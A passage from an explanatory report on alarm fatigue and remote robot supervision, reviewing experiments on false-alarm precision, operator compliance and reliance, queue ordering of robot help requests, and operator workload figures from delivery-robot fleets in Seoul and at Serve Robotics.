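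In the first experiment, the 56 students could not inspect the containers. By the second half, they were answering about 16% of alarms at 10% precision and nearly all of them at 70% and 90%. Most students did not match their response rate to the alarms' precision, although the averages at the lower precisions looked as if they did. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. A robot company that looked only at its average response rate could miss the same split among its operators, and an emergency request might reach one who ignores most requests.

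Ignoring the alarms was a good strategy in that experiment because participants lost as many points for a needless rework as for a missed fault. It can be a bad strategy when a missed emergency is far worse than a wasted check. Suppose 10 of 100 urgent flags are real, and an operator can't tell which before opening them. If the operator matches their response rate to the share of real flags, they open 10. On average, one of those is real, so they waste nine checks and leave nine emergencies unanswered.

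| Strategy | Emergencies missed | Wasted checks | Cost if a miss equals one wasted check | Cost if a miss equals 1,000 wasted checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open every flag | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Match (open 10 in 100) | 9 | 9 | 18 | 9,009 |
| Ignore every flag | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10,000 |

With precision p, a cost M for each missed emergency and a cost C for each wasted check, the average cost per flag is:

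- opening every flag: (1 − p) × C
- ignoring every flag: p × M
- matching: p × (1 − p) × (M + C)

Matching mixes the other two strategies, so its expected loss always lies between theirs, and one of them is always at least as good. In the imaginary fleet, where 3.7% of urgent flags marked real emergencies, a matching operator would open about one flag in 27 and so catch about one flagged emergency in 27.

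The plant experiment also helps to separate distrust from dulling by alarm volume. Manzey's group changed precision by varying how many containers were faulty, while keeping the detector's hit rate at 80% and its false-alarm rate at 40%. Those rates imply about 42 alarms per 100 containers at 10% precision and about 73 at 90%. The students who ignored the most alarms had therefore received the fewest, which distrust of the alarm can explain but volume can't. However, the two blocks of testing lasted only about 13 minutes each, which left very little time for dulling by volume to develop.

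### When people can check

Remote operators can usually inspect the situation, because live video comes with the request. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students open an image that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the students could not do their arithmetic.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even at 10% precision, the students checked nearly every alarm, nobody ignored more than 90% of them, and 98% of their decisions about alarms were correct. This reduced their output in the main task, where students in the groups with precisions of 50% or less placed an average of 60.5 orders, compared with 74.7 in the first experiment. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference, and only three of 60 students then ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

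Adding a third task made much more difference. At 10% precision, students left most alarms unanswered, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90% of them. Students at 30% precision still checked more often than they did anything else. Bliss and Dunn had earlier found that a heavier workload strengthens the cry-wolf effect.

This suggests that easy checking protects robot operators against distrust on a quiet shift, but protects them less when several things need attention at once. It also suggests that better video can help only to a limited extent, because many students in the last experiment stopped using the same eight-second check that students in the second experiment had.

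### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, a researcher on warnings, argued in 2001 and 2004 that compliance with an alarm should depend on its precision (the share of alarms that are correct), and reliance on its silence should depend on its negative predictive value (the share of silences that are correct). A false alarm gives no logical reason to doubt a silence, since a detector that sounds too readily is unlikely to stay quiet in a real emergency.

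If Meyer is right, false alarms should slow people's responses to alarms without affecting their other work while the alarm is silent. Misses should draw their attention away from that work but not slow their responses when an alarm sounds.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tested how pilots rely on imperfect warning aids, using 39 student pilots and an eye tracker. Each pilot flew a simulated drone to a series of targets, inspected them by camera, looked for camouflaged objects on the way and watched gauges for system failures. Ten failures occurred during the session. One group had no warning aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that the researchers rated as 60% reliable. One of these two aids produced three false alarms and one miss, and the other produced one false alarm and three misses.

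| Warning aid | Response time, low workload (seconds) | Response time, high workload (seconds) | Failures caught, high workload | Share of gaze on the gauges, low workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 11.5 | 92% | 13.0% |
| Perfect | 2.2 | 4.8 | 100% | 5.7% |
| Prone to false alarms | 3.0 | 23.3 | 42% | 11.3% |
| Prone to misses | 3.4 | 14.8 | 58% | 18.6% |

When workload was low, every group caught every failure, and even a poor aid made pilots faster than no aid. But when a failure coincided with a camera inspection, pilots with the aid prone to false alarms did worse than they would have with no aid. They took an average of 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with 4.5 seconds for pilots with a perfect aid and 4.0 for those whose aid was prone to misses. After looking, they also took about seven seconds longer to respond than the perfect-aid group, apparently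 to make sure that the failure was real.

Most of these results fit Meyer's account. Misses led pilots to look at the gauges more while the aid was silent but did not slow their response to alerts, whereas false alarms did slow it. The account fits less well with the finding that pilots whose aid was prone to false alarms looked at the gauges about twice as much as those with the perfect aid, although their aid missed only one failure.

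Three is a very small number of false alarms to cause such a large delay. The researchers had told each group whether its aid would lean towards false alarms or misses, so the pilots may have been responding partly to what they had been told. If so, the experiment measured distrust and hardly any fatigue. The percentages are also rough, because each pilot had only a few failures under high workload.

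Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, addressed the small numbers by using a simpler task without a drone. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while working out whether a hard-to-read gauge had left its safe range. After practice, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a failure. The aid prone to false alarms announced all 40 failures and raised 32 false alarms, for a precision of 56%. The aid prone to misses announced only eight of the 40 failures and raised no false alarms. Both aids were right on 48 of the 80 trials, or 60%.

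Students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm from the aid prone to false alarms, compared with 0.41 seconds with a perfect aid and 0.37 seconds with the aid prone to misses. Students without an aid responded to the same failures in 0.91 seconds. Those with the aid prone to false alarms agreed with 93% of its true alarms, so they usually responded, but late. They also wrongly accepted 35% of its false alarms, even though the gauge was always in front of them.

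Their tracking also suffered in the seconds before any alarm sounded. The average error in that period was 243 with the aid prone to false alarms and 182 with the aid prone to misses, compared with about 100 to 130 with a perfect aid or none. The difference between the two imperfect aids could be chance, but the difference between the aid prone to false alarms and the perfect aid was too large for that. This second difference contradicts the idea that false alarms affect only compliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and come to regard the aid as generally bad.

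They also acknowledge that this aid interrupted people more often. It sounded 72 times in 80 trials, compared with 40 times for the perfect aid and eight for the aid prone to misses. Because the number of alarms changed along with their precision, the results could reflect distrust, disruption from frequent alarms, or both. The plant experiment, in which the least trusted alarm also sounded least often, makes distrust the more likely cause of the slower responses, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the poorer tracking.

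Later results conflict on whether false alarms also reduce reliance. In the plant, students trusted the green light as long as misses were rare, however many false alarms they had experienced. But reviewers now list the experiment in Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler's *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* among those in which compliance and reliance are not fully separate. The disagreement may come partly from the measures. Glancing at a gauge takes almost no effort, so people may do it when they have only mild doubts, but they need much stronger doubts to override a green light.

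False alarms are also probably not always worse than misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a cockpit alert for approaching aircraft, first with equal numbers of false alarms and misses and then with four times as many false alarms. With more false alarms, the pilots complied less but judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better. About 72% of those alerts were still real, a higher share than in the gauge experiment, which may be why the false alarms did less harm. However, according to the abstract of Colcombe's dissertation on the same kind of alert, tracking got worse as false alarms increased.

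Compliance, or how readily operators respond to alerts, is probably the larger concern for robot fleets. Waymo's agents do not watch cars that have not asked for help, so the company has already decided that they will assume those cars do not need it.

### How reliable an aid has to be

Wickens and Dixon pooled 35 results from 20 studies in 2007 to find how reliable an automated aid must be to help its user. According to Schuler's summary in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), people did better with the aid than without it when its reliability was above about 70%, and worse when it was below that. Reliability explained 41% of the variation between results, so the 70% threshold is an average, and individual tasks differ widely from it.

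Applying this figure to robots' help requests would be a mistake, because reliability in experiments like the drone study counts correct silences as well as correct alarms. By that measure, the urgent flag in the imaginary fleet is 95% reliable. It is right on about 950 of 1,000 stops, but nearly all of those are ordinary stops that it leaves unmarked, and only 3.7% of its flags are real. Reliability and precision stay fairly close in a laboratory where half the trials contain a failure, but precision falls well below reliability when emergencies are rare.

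Schuler's meta-analysis treats alarms and silences separately. It covers 22 studies published up to June 2021 in which people did two tasks at once. For each rise of 10 percentage points in precision, people accepted about 7 percentage points more alarms without checking them, and checked about 5 points fewer. People were more likely to check an alarm than accept it blindly when precision was below around 70%, which is sensible, and more likely to accept it blindly when precision was higher. However, the estimate for checking alarms is based on only three articles, and Schuler did not analyse response times, so the results don't show how long people delayed checking.

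Schuler then ran an experiment with 125 people, 25 at each of five levels of alarm quality, and gave them feedback after every trial. As Meyer had predicted, they adjusted their response to alarms according to how often alarms were right, and their response to silences according to how often silences were right. This supports the view that people learn the cry-wolf effect from an alarm's record, which also means they could unlearn it.

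Schuler describes work by Hutchinson and colleagues in which people classified underwater vessels with an aid whose reliability switched between 55% and 95%. Their use of the aid crept up when it improved and fell by more when it got worse. If a company fixed a source of false requests, its operators might therefore take some time to adjust to the improvement.

Few of these experiments last longer than an afternoon. One exception, by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in 2016, kept people working with a 75% reliable aid in a simulated warehouse for two or four days. Compliance and reliance both rose over that time, and overstating or understating the aid's quality to people beforehand made no difference. This is some evidence that people's response to a moderately good aid doesn't steadily decline. The experiment didn't test an alarm that is wrong 19 times in 20, or follow people through a year of shifts.

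### Air traffic controllers

Controllers have worked with imperfect alarms for years, and real aircraft depend on their response. The conflict alert on a controller's screen warns that two aircraft are on course to come closer than the required separation. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar tracks around 497 of these alerts from five American facilities to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course and how long the change took.

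Forty-seven per cent of the alerts were false. Controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts did not respond to true alerts later or less often than other controllers, and their aircraft did not lose separation more often. The researchers concluded that the cry-wolf effect, in which false alerts breed distrust, appeared to be absent.

This is the strongest field evidence that false alarms don't necessarily slow professionals down. How far it applies to robot operators depends on why no slowdown appeared.

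One likely reason is that controllers watch the traffic continuously and could see the danger themselves. Wickens and colleagues found that they had often acted before the alert appeared. An alert that arrives after the controller has dealt with the problem can be useless but harmless. A prompt course change is therefore weak evidence that the controller trusts the alert. A better test would be a true alert about a conflict the controller had not noticed. Remote operators are normally in that position when one of hundreds of robots requests help.

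The false alerts may also have made sense to the people receiving them. A conflict alert is based on a projection, so it can sound when two aircraft are converging even if one is about to level off as planned. In Wickens and Colcombe's simulator, an aircraft due to pass at 3 miles counted as a conflict and one due to pass at 4 miles did not, so an alert for the second was wrong by only a mile. A controller who sees why the alert sounded has less reason to think the system is broken. Alert counts alone cannot confirm this explanation, but if it is right, such alerts differ from a robot's false report that it is stuck when it is clearly waiting at a red light.

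Precision also matters, and 53% of the controllers' alerts were true. Manzey and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people mostly responded quickly when precision was 39% or higher and became slow at 25%. The precision of the controllers' alerts was well above 39%, so quick responses would be expected, especially from people who could check for themselves. The radar study therefore conflicts with the experiments less than it first appears to. It did not test the precision of 10% or less that rare emergencies tend to produce.

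The comparison between facilities was also a fairly weak test. All five had many false alerts, so the study had no group of controllers who had rarely seen one, and a modest effect would be hard to detect across only five sites.

Other counts of controllers' alerts look worse. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at facilities handling aircraft en route. They based the estimate partly on how long alerts lasted and whether controllers responded. As in hospitals, this method is problematic because an alert that a controller wrongly ignores is more likely to be counted as a nuisance. According to *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, controllers did not respond to most of the alerts examined, many of which were very brief.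 Ignoring an alert that is about to stop may be good judgement, as with infants' oxygen alarms.

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examines the upper airspace of West Africa, where one system produced 315 short-term conflict alerts in 11 months. The paper warns that controllers could start ignoring alerts if false ones are frequent and sound the same as other alarms. The controllers also had other tools for anticipating conflicts, and these worked accurately.

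### Alarms that show how sure they are

An ordinary alarm shows only whether the detector's score has passed a single threshold. A likelihood alarm uses two or more thresholds, so a high score might produce a red signal and a borderline score an amber one. In principle, operators could respond to red at once and finish their current task before checking amber, so weak alarms would do less to discourage them from responding to strong ones.

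Results for alarms with more than two levels have been mixed. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz gave six students about 8,000 trials each and found that a four-level alarm helped them only when the tracking task was hard. Wickens and Colcombe compared a two-level alert with a three-level one that turned amber, or spoke the word "traffic", for borderline cases, and found no overall benefit from the extra level. In their first experiment, with 12 pilots, it made responses faster when tracking was easy and slower when it was hard, the reverse of what the 1988 study would suggest. In Colcombe's dissertation, likelihood alerts did not make up for the drawbacks of a lower threshold.

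One possible reason is that the top-level alert was about as likely to be real as the plain alert, based on Wickens and Colcombe's event counts. In the first experiment, 30 of the 37 top-level alerts were real (81%), compared with 36 of the 46 plain alerts (78%). In the second, the figures were 71% and 72%. People can benefit from treating alert levels differently only if the levels differ clearly in precision.

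Likelihood alarms seem more useful when people have no other way to check them. Manzey and colleagues cite work by Wiczorek and Manzey in which such alarms significantly improved decisions under that condition. But people don't always make good use of a stated confidence level. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an accurate aid showed an answer and an estimate of its certainty on every trial, yet people used it so poorly that they gained much less than they would have from a human partner. Schuler told people an aid's record in advance and found that they adapted only slightly faster than people who had to learn it by experience.

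A robot fleet could gain more than these pilots did, because its plain alarm is much less precise to begin with. Suppose the imaginary fleet adds a stricter threshold that flags 60% of emergencies and only 0.2% of ordinary stops, and marks those flags red. Per 1,000 stops, operators would see about three red flags, of which 38% would be real. The other flags, about 49 of them, would be amber, and only about 1 in 69 would be real. Operators would have good reason to interrupt other work for a red flag. But more than a third of the emergencies the detector caught would be marked amber, and operators who learned to ignore amber would miss them.

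## Robot rescue teams in simulation and the order of the queue

In the drone and plant experiments, a single aid raised every alarm, but someone supervising six or eight robots may have several requests waiting at once and must decide which robot to help first while keeping up with other work. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University have studied this with simulated search-and-rescue robots that report their own faults.

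Their participants came from the university, had never controlled robots and worked in 15-minute sessions in which the robots' alarms were genuine. These experiments are therefore better evidence about attention and overload than about fatigue from false requests. Only one of the robot-team experiments described here deliberately varied false alarms, and it used a software assistant called RoboLeader.

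### Robots as customers, the operator as the server

The researchers modelled the operator as a server in a queue, like a clerk at a counter, and the robots as customers. A robot works alone for a while (its neglect time) before it needs help, and helping it takes the operator some time (the interaction time). While one robot works alone, the operator can help others. The largest team that one person can manage, called the fan-out, is therefore roughly:

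fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If robots run for 10 minutes between problems and each problem takes 2 minutes to fix, one operator could manage six. Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, calls this kind of figure an upper bound. It leaves out the time a robot waits when two fail at once and the time the operator needs to understand each new situation. Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024), in *Show Me What's Wrong*, cite work by Cummings and colleagues in which counting these delays cut the number of vehicles an operator could manage by 36% to 67%. That would reduce the team of six to between two and four.

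The queue model also suggests that software can help by picking the order that gets the most done, if operators work equally well whichever robot comes next. The researchers called this assumption the attention scheduling hypothesis and designed their experiments to test it.

### No alarms, all alarms or one at a time

In *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams*, Chien, Wang and colleagues (2011) recruited 31 people to supervise six simulated robots searching a furnished office building, and lost one person's data in a computer crash. The participants' main task was to spot victims in the robots' camera images and mark their positions on a map. The robots followed set routes and failed at set points, for example by getting stuck in a corner. The operator then had to select the failed robot and drive it by hand to its next waypoint, where it could carry on alone. All the faults were equally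 hard to fix.

After 15 minutes of training, each operator worked one session under each of three arrangements. The first had no alarms, so operators had to notice stuck robots from the small camera pictures and the map. The second showed all alarms on a panel that listed every robot, in green if it was working and yellow if it had a problem. In the third, the panel showed only the oldest fault, and the next one appeared once the operator had fixed that fault or given up on the robot by pressing a "Dead" button.

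Lewis, Chien and colleagues give the detailed results in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*. The times in the table exceed the 900-second session because they are totals of the delays across the team.

| Total time per session (seconds) | No alarms | All alarms | Oldest alarm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a fault to selecting that robot | 1,210 | 933 | 1,120 |
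| From a victim appearing on camera to selecting that robot | 1,559 | 1,303 | 1,548 |
| Robots left without attention | 1,629 | 1,741 | 1,887 |

The area searched, the number of victims found and the operators' ratings of their workload did not differ significantly between the arrangements, but reaction times did. Operators got to victims about 16% sooner when they saw all the alarms than when they saw only the oldest or none. They also got to faulty robots 23% sooner with all the alarms than with none, but the researchers report no significant difference there between showing all the alarms and showing only the oldest.

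Six robots running for 900 seconds make 5,400 robot-seconds. Robots stood faulty and unnoticed for about 22% of that time without alarms and about 17% with all alarms. This reduction is useful, but it did not lead operators to find more victims.

The paper is less clear about the effect of alarms after an operator had selected a robot, because its results and summary table disagree. In the results, operators took an average of 17.6 seconds to mark a victim with all alarms and 14.9 seconds with none, but the table lists them as faster with all alarms. If the results are right, operators with all alarms lost a little of the time they had gained.

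Showing operators only one alarm was meant to spare them the work of choosing, but it had no significant advantage over showing no alarms, and operators left robots unattended for longer. A robot company that hides most of its queue to prevent alarm fatigue could get the same result, at least when most of the requests are real.

### Choosing the order

When all faults take the same time to fix, software gains nothing by reordering the queue. When some take longer than others, the best-known rule is shortest job first, in which the operator always takes the request that needs the least time. Suppose three requests arrive almost together, with robot A's a moment before the others. Robot A is stuck on a railway crossing and will take 10 minutes to free, robot B needs a 1-minute camera check, and robot C needs 2 minutes of steering around a chair.

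| Order | A waits (minutes) | B waits (minutes) | C waits (minutes) | Average wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served (A, B, C) | 0 | 10 | 11 | 7.0 |
| Shortest job first (B, C, A) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.3 |

Shortest-job-first works because an early job delays everyone behind it. If the operator handles n requests that take s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ minutes, in that order, then:

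total waiting = (n − 1) × s₁ + (n − 2) × s₂ + … + 1 × sₙ₋₁

Each job's length adds to the wait of every job behind it, so the longest job should go last, where it delays no others.

In this example, however, the longest job is the emergency. A waits three minutes on the railway line so that B and C can go first. If two more 2-minute requests arrive during those three minutes, A waits seven minutes, and a steady enough stream of short requests could keep it waiting indefinitely. Trivial requests are usually quick to deal with, so shortest-job-first tends to put them ahead of a slow emergency.

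Moving A ahead of B shortens A's wait by one minute and lengthens B's by ten, so the swap is worthwhile if a minute of delay harms A more than ten times as much as it harms B. Moving A ahead of C shortens A's wait by two minutes and lengthens C's by ten, so a minute of delay only has to harm A more than five times as much as it harms C. A robot in the path of a train easily meets both conditions, which is why triage ranks requests by urgency instead of length.

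The second Pittsburgh experiment avoided this problem because its faults took different amounts of time to fix, but none was more dangerous than the others. Thirty people each supervised eight robots. A robot could get stuck, respond to the controls two or three seconds late, show a frozen camera picture or stop updating its position on the map. Ten other people had timed the repairs beforehand. They fixed stuck robots and frozen cameras fastest, and took longest when the robot's map position was missing.

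Participants worked with a full list of alarms, a single alarm chosen by shortest-job-first, and a single alarm chosen by first-come-first-served. They again found about the same number of victims in each condition, but Lewis and colleagues report other differences.

| Average per session | All alarms, operator chooses | Shortest job first | First come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults fixed | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
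| Victims seen by a camera but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Wrong marks on the map | 1.13 | 1.2 | 2 |

Operators who chose the order themselves fixed significantly more faults than those working first-come-first-served. Operators working shortest-job-first also fixed more than the first-come-first-served group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. According to Sycara, operators who chose their own order did not follow shortest-job-first. Imposing that rule should therefore have led to more fixed faults than letting them choose, but operators fixed about as many either way.

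One possible reason is that operators chose robots close to the one they had just helped, where they already knew the surroundings. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested this in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* by measuring the distance between each robot an operator selected and the previous one. In the first experiment, the average distance was 23.1 when operators saw all the alarms and 22.7 when the software chose the alarm. In the second, the three arrangements did not differ significantly either. Distance therefore doesn't explain the result. Lewis and colleagues had also suggested that people switch tasks less efficiently when they don't choose the next task themselves, but the experiments neither confirmed nor ruled this out.

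The full list also had drawbacks. Operators found it more frustrating than either single-alarm queue, and they overlooked more of the victims who appeared on camera. Victims were the real emergencies in this task, but they set off no alarm, while a stuck robot turned yellow on the panel. Operators may have missed victims because they were attending to the problems shown on the panel. A robotaxi operator working through a list of stopped cars could similarly overlook a danger on camera.

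### When software reports only half the faults

In a later experiment, *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control*, Chien, Lin and colleagues (2018) divided 48 students between four versions of the rescue task with six robots. The students saw either the full list or a single alarm chosen by shortest-job-first, and the software reported either 90% or 50% of the faults. It missed the rest but raised no false alarms.

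The operators with 90% reporting therefore had more requests, but no more false ones. They fixed more faults, which suggests that the number of requests alone did not quickly dull their response. Fifteen minutes is too short to rule out dulling over a full shift, and the change also affected reliance, the habit of assuming that no request means no fault. When the software missed half the faults, operators with the full list selected robots through the camera pictures more often, which suggests that they had begun checking for faults themselves.

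The extra requests took attention from the main task. When the software reported 90% of faults, operators marked a smaller share of the victims who appeared on camera, mostly in the groups with the full list. Some of that drop may reflect more victims to mark, because robots that get help sooner cover more ground and pass more people. But operators with the full list and 90% reporting also rated their workload highest, while those with the single alarm at the same reporting rate rated theirs lowest.

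Chien and colleagues used a statistical method called a hidden Markov model to infer from the order of operators' clicks what they were attending to. With the full list and 90% reporting, operators tended to take a robot from the list, drive it clear, set it back to automatic and return to the list for another. With the single alarm, they more often went back to the camera pictures.

The single-alarm groups performed about equally well whether the software reported 90% or 50% of faults, which the researchers count in favour of shortest-job-first. But these operators rarely selected robots through the alarm panel, so their performance may have been stable partly because they mostly ignored the aid. Chien, Lewis and colleagues had judged the two kinds of queue equivalent in an earlier report on the same experiment, *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot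 Control* (2012).

### Needless recommendations from RoboLeader

*Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* (Chen, Barnes and Kenny, 2011) directly tested false alarms in a robot team. Forty people each managed four simulated ground robots on a military mission. They searched the robots' video for armed insurgents, watched gauges, answered spoken questions and rerouted robots when something blocked the way or a new area became important. An assistant called RoboLeader recommended the new routes.

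For half the participants, RoboLeader sometimes recommended a change when nothing had happened. In a half-hour mission, five of its nine recommendations were needed in the worse version (a precision of 56%) and five of six in the better one (83%). For the other half, it made no needless recommendations but missed events, offering a route for only two of ten events in the worse version and eight of ten in the better one. Participants could check a recommendation against the map, where an icon marked each real event.

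The groups that received needless recommendations dealt correctly with at least 95% of routes. The groups whose assistant missed events had to notice those events and plan the routes themselves, and they dealt correctly with between 65% and 76%. They also found fewer insurgents. But they knew more about the mission as a whole, answering 30% to 40% of questions about it correctly, compared with 16% to 26% in the groups that received needless recommendations. Like the drone pilots whose aid missed failures, they probably kept a closer watch themselves.

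So false alarms did not lead people to neglect real recommendations. This fits the plant experiment, in which the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared once people could check an alarm. But it is weak evidence about a robot fleet. Nine recommendations in half an hour is a light load, and even the worse version had a precision of 56%, compared with 3.7% for urgent flags in the imaginary fleet. The researchers also told participants which kind of error to expect. They measured how many routes people handled correctly but not how quickly they reacted, and in the gauge experiment false alarms mainly made people slower.

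A robot's real failures may also put people off helping it. In one experiment that Bahodi and colleagues cite, 81.3% of people who had seen no earlier failures were willing to help a robot, compared with 59.4% of those who had watched it make two major errors. If the same holds for remote operators, they could become less willing to help a robot even if it never sends a false request.

### Robots that correct themselves

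Bahodi and colleagues studied warnings that sometimes needed no action. Twenty-two participants, mostly students, watched three or six simulated robots follow planned paths across a map. Every five seconds, another robot began to stray. Six seconds later, it either returned to its path by itself or stopped, unless the participant had already redirected it. In some sessions, a warning icon appeared beside the straying robot's name, while in others participants had to spot the problem on the map. The researchers excluded one person who preferred to watch without helping.

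With six robots, people reacted an average of 2.1 seconds sooner when they had warnings, and the median number of robots that stopped completely fell from two to zero. With three robots, they reacted about one second sooner, and the number of stops did not change significantly.

People stepped in so fast that few robots had a chance to correct themselves. With six robots and no warnings, a median of 18% of the straying robots recovered on their own. In every other condition the median was zero. Some of these quick interventions must have been unnecessary, but they made sense because participants earned points for each second a robot stayed on its path and lost none for stepping in without need. Each session also lasted only two and a half minutes. A Waymo agent has much more experience of requests that resolve themselves, and also has other cars waiting.

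### Interruptions and experience

Answering a request can also make an operator miss the next problem. Dahiya, Cai and colleagues studied this at the University of Waterloo in Canada in their 2023 paper *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*. Their 39 participants watched recorded video from either four or nine robots driving through a building and reported any that stopped, circled or turned from side to side. In two of the three sessions, a notification interrupted them after 15 to 40 seconds, and they had to either answer questions about a possibly faulty robot or retype a short message.

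The interruptions made no significant difference to how many faults people reported or how fast they reported them. The number of robots mattered far more, and people with nine robots did worse on both measures. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by RoboLeader's developers, people found about three-quarters of targets with four robots and just over 60% with eight.

But the Waterloo result leaves out the most obvious effect of an interruption, which is that the robot waits while the operator is away from the video. If a fault began while someone was answering questions or typing, the researchers started timing only when that person returned to the video. Suppose a robot fails at the start of a 20-second message and the participant reports it 5 seconds after coming back. The researchers would record 5 seconds, but the robot would have waited 25. Dahiya and colleagues did find that people picked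 up the task again without much trouble, but each session included only two minutes of watching. Even so, participants rated their workload higher with interruptions, especially when they had to retype messages unrelated to the robots.

Experience changes how long people wait before they help. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some background in robotics or artificial intelligence, and five were experienced. Participants could step in once per tunnel by placing a waypoint for the robot. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much of the tunnel the robot covered with that help.

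Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups, and the robot did no better with their help than without it. The more experienced groups gave the robot more time to recover on its own, and it covered more ground after they helped. One participant with some background waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was against a wall, because it sometimes solved the problem by then. In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better alone than with human help.

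The experiment had only five experienced operators, so the size of the difference is uncertain. They were slower but gave better help, and the robot had never sent them a request. A company that compared new operators with veterans would probably also find the veterans slower, and might blame years of trivial requests even though experienced operators can be slower without them. A fair test of veterans would therefore use emergencies that require an immediate response.

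Novices were also about as confident in their decisions as the experienced operators, with average self-ratings of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, though only 19 people gave usable ratings. Most participants said they would rather the robot asked for help than have to judge for themselves when to step in. They had not yet had to answer such requests, so their preference might change after a week of trivial ones.

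## How many requests reach one operator in working robot fleets

Laboratory researchers knew how many requests each participant received. Robot companies can count the requests their operators receive but rarely publish the number. They do publish how many robots each operator covers, but that is a poor guide to workload unless we also know how often each robot asks for help.

### Twenty robots in Seoul

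Baemin, a South Korean delivery platform run by Woowa Brothers, began using robots to carry groceries from a shop in Seoul's Gangnam district in February 2025. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports that one operator could oversee two or three robots at the start and can now oversee more than 20. Over the same period, remote interventions per delivery fell to about one-eighth of the initial rate. By April 2026, one operator could already oversee 10 or more robots, according to 변 (2026), in *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다*.

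The two changes almost cancel out. An operator's load is:

interventions per operator = robots per operator × deliveries per robot × interventions per delivery

If each robot makes as many deliveries as before, an operator with 20 robots at one-eighth of the original intervention rate has the same load as an operator with 2.5 robots at the original rate (20 ÷ 8 = 2.5). The operator therefore steps in as often as before. Better autonomy reduces an operator's work only if the company doesn't use all of the improvement to give each operator more robots.

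The assumption that each robot makes as many deliveries now as at launch is doubtful. At launch, four robots drove a total of 56 kilometres a month, or 14 each. More than 20 robots now drive over 7,000 kilometres a month, or about 350 each, which is 25 times as far. The average distance per order has also risen by 17%, so each robot may be making about 21 times as many deliveries. If so, the operator's load would also be about 21 times what it was at launch.

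But launch is a poor starting point for comparison, because each robot then covered less than half a kilometre a day. *장마철에도 25분만에 '띵동'…로봇, 배달시장 '게임체인저' 부상* (전, 2026) reports that robot orders in June 2026 were about 240% higher than a year earlier, or 3.4 times as many. The fleet has grown about fivefold since launch. If most of that growth came in the same 12 months, deliveries per robot may hardly have changed, and the simple calculation would be about right.

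Even a ratio of 20 robots per operator may overstate the operator's workload. The fleet covers 7,000 kilometres a month and runs 14 hours a day, which works out at about 17 kilometres an hour for all the robots combined. If a moving robot averages 5 kilometres an hour, a walking pace, only three or four are moving at any moment.

The 99.2% in Lee's headline is the share of distance that the robots covered without human intervention, not the share of journeys. An operator could help on every 2-kilometre journey, for 16 metres each time, and the figure would still be 99.2%. Time that a robot spends stopped, waiting for an answer, doesn't affect the figure because the robot covers no distance.

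Woowa Brothers' operators also used to watch every robot continuously, but now the system gives them a task only when a robot needs help. This could have reduced interventions even if the robots had not improved, because people watching a robot often step in before they need to, as the novices did in the tunnel experiment. The change also means that interventions are no longer the same as requests. If an operator opens a request and closes it after seeing that the robot is fine, the company may not count an intervention, but the operator has still received a trivial request.

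One operator can apparently now cover the entire Gangnam fleet. This is efficient on an ordinary day, but if three robots stop at once and only one operator is on duty, two robots have to wait.

### One-third fewer interventions at Serve

Serve Robotics, an American company, has more than 2,000 delivery robots. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) describes the company's December 2026 announcement of new navigation software, which learns from camera and laser data instead of following hand-written rules. During early rollout, the software cut supervisor interventions by a third and raised speeds by more than 50% in difficult, crowded places.

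If the one-third cut in interventions applies to each delivery, a supervisor could oversee 50% more robots with the same load. But if each robot also completes 50% more deliveries an hour, the supervisor would have to intervene as often as before with the same number of robots. The speed increase should have a smaller effect in practice, because it applies only in crowded places and robots also spend time loading and waiting.

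Nobody outside Serve can convert the one-third cut into a number of requests because, as BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* points out, the company does not disclose how often its deliveries need remote help. A supervisor whose interventions fell from 60 an hour to 40 would still be far busier than one whose interventions fell from three to two.

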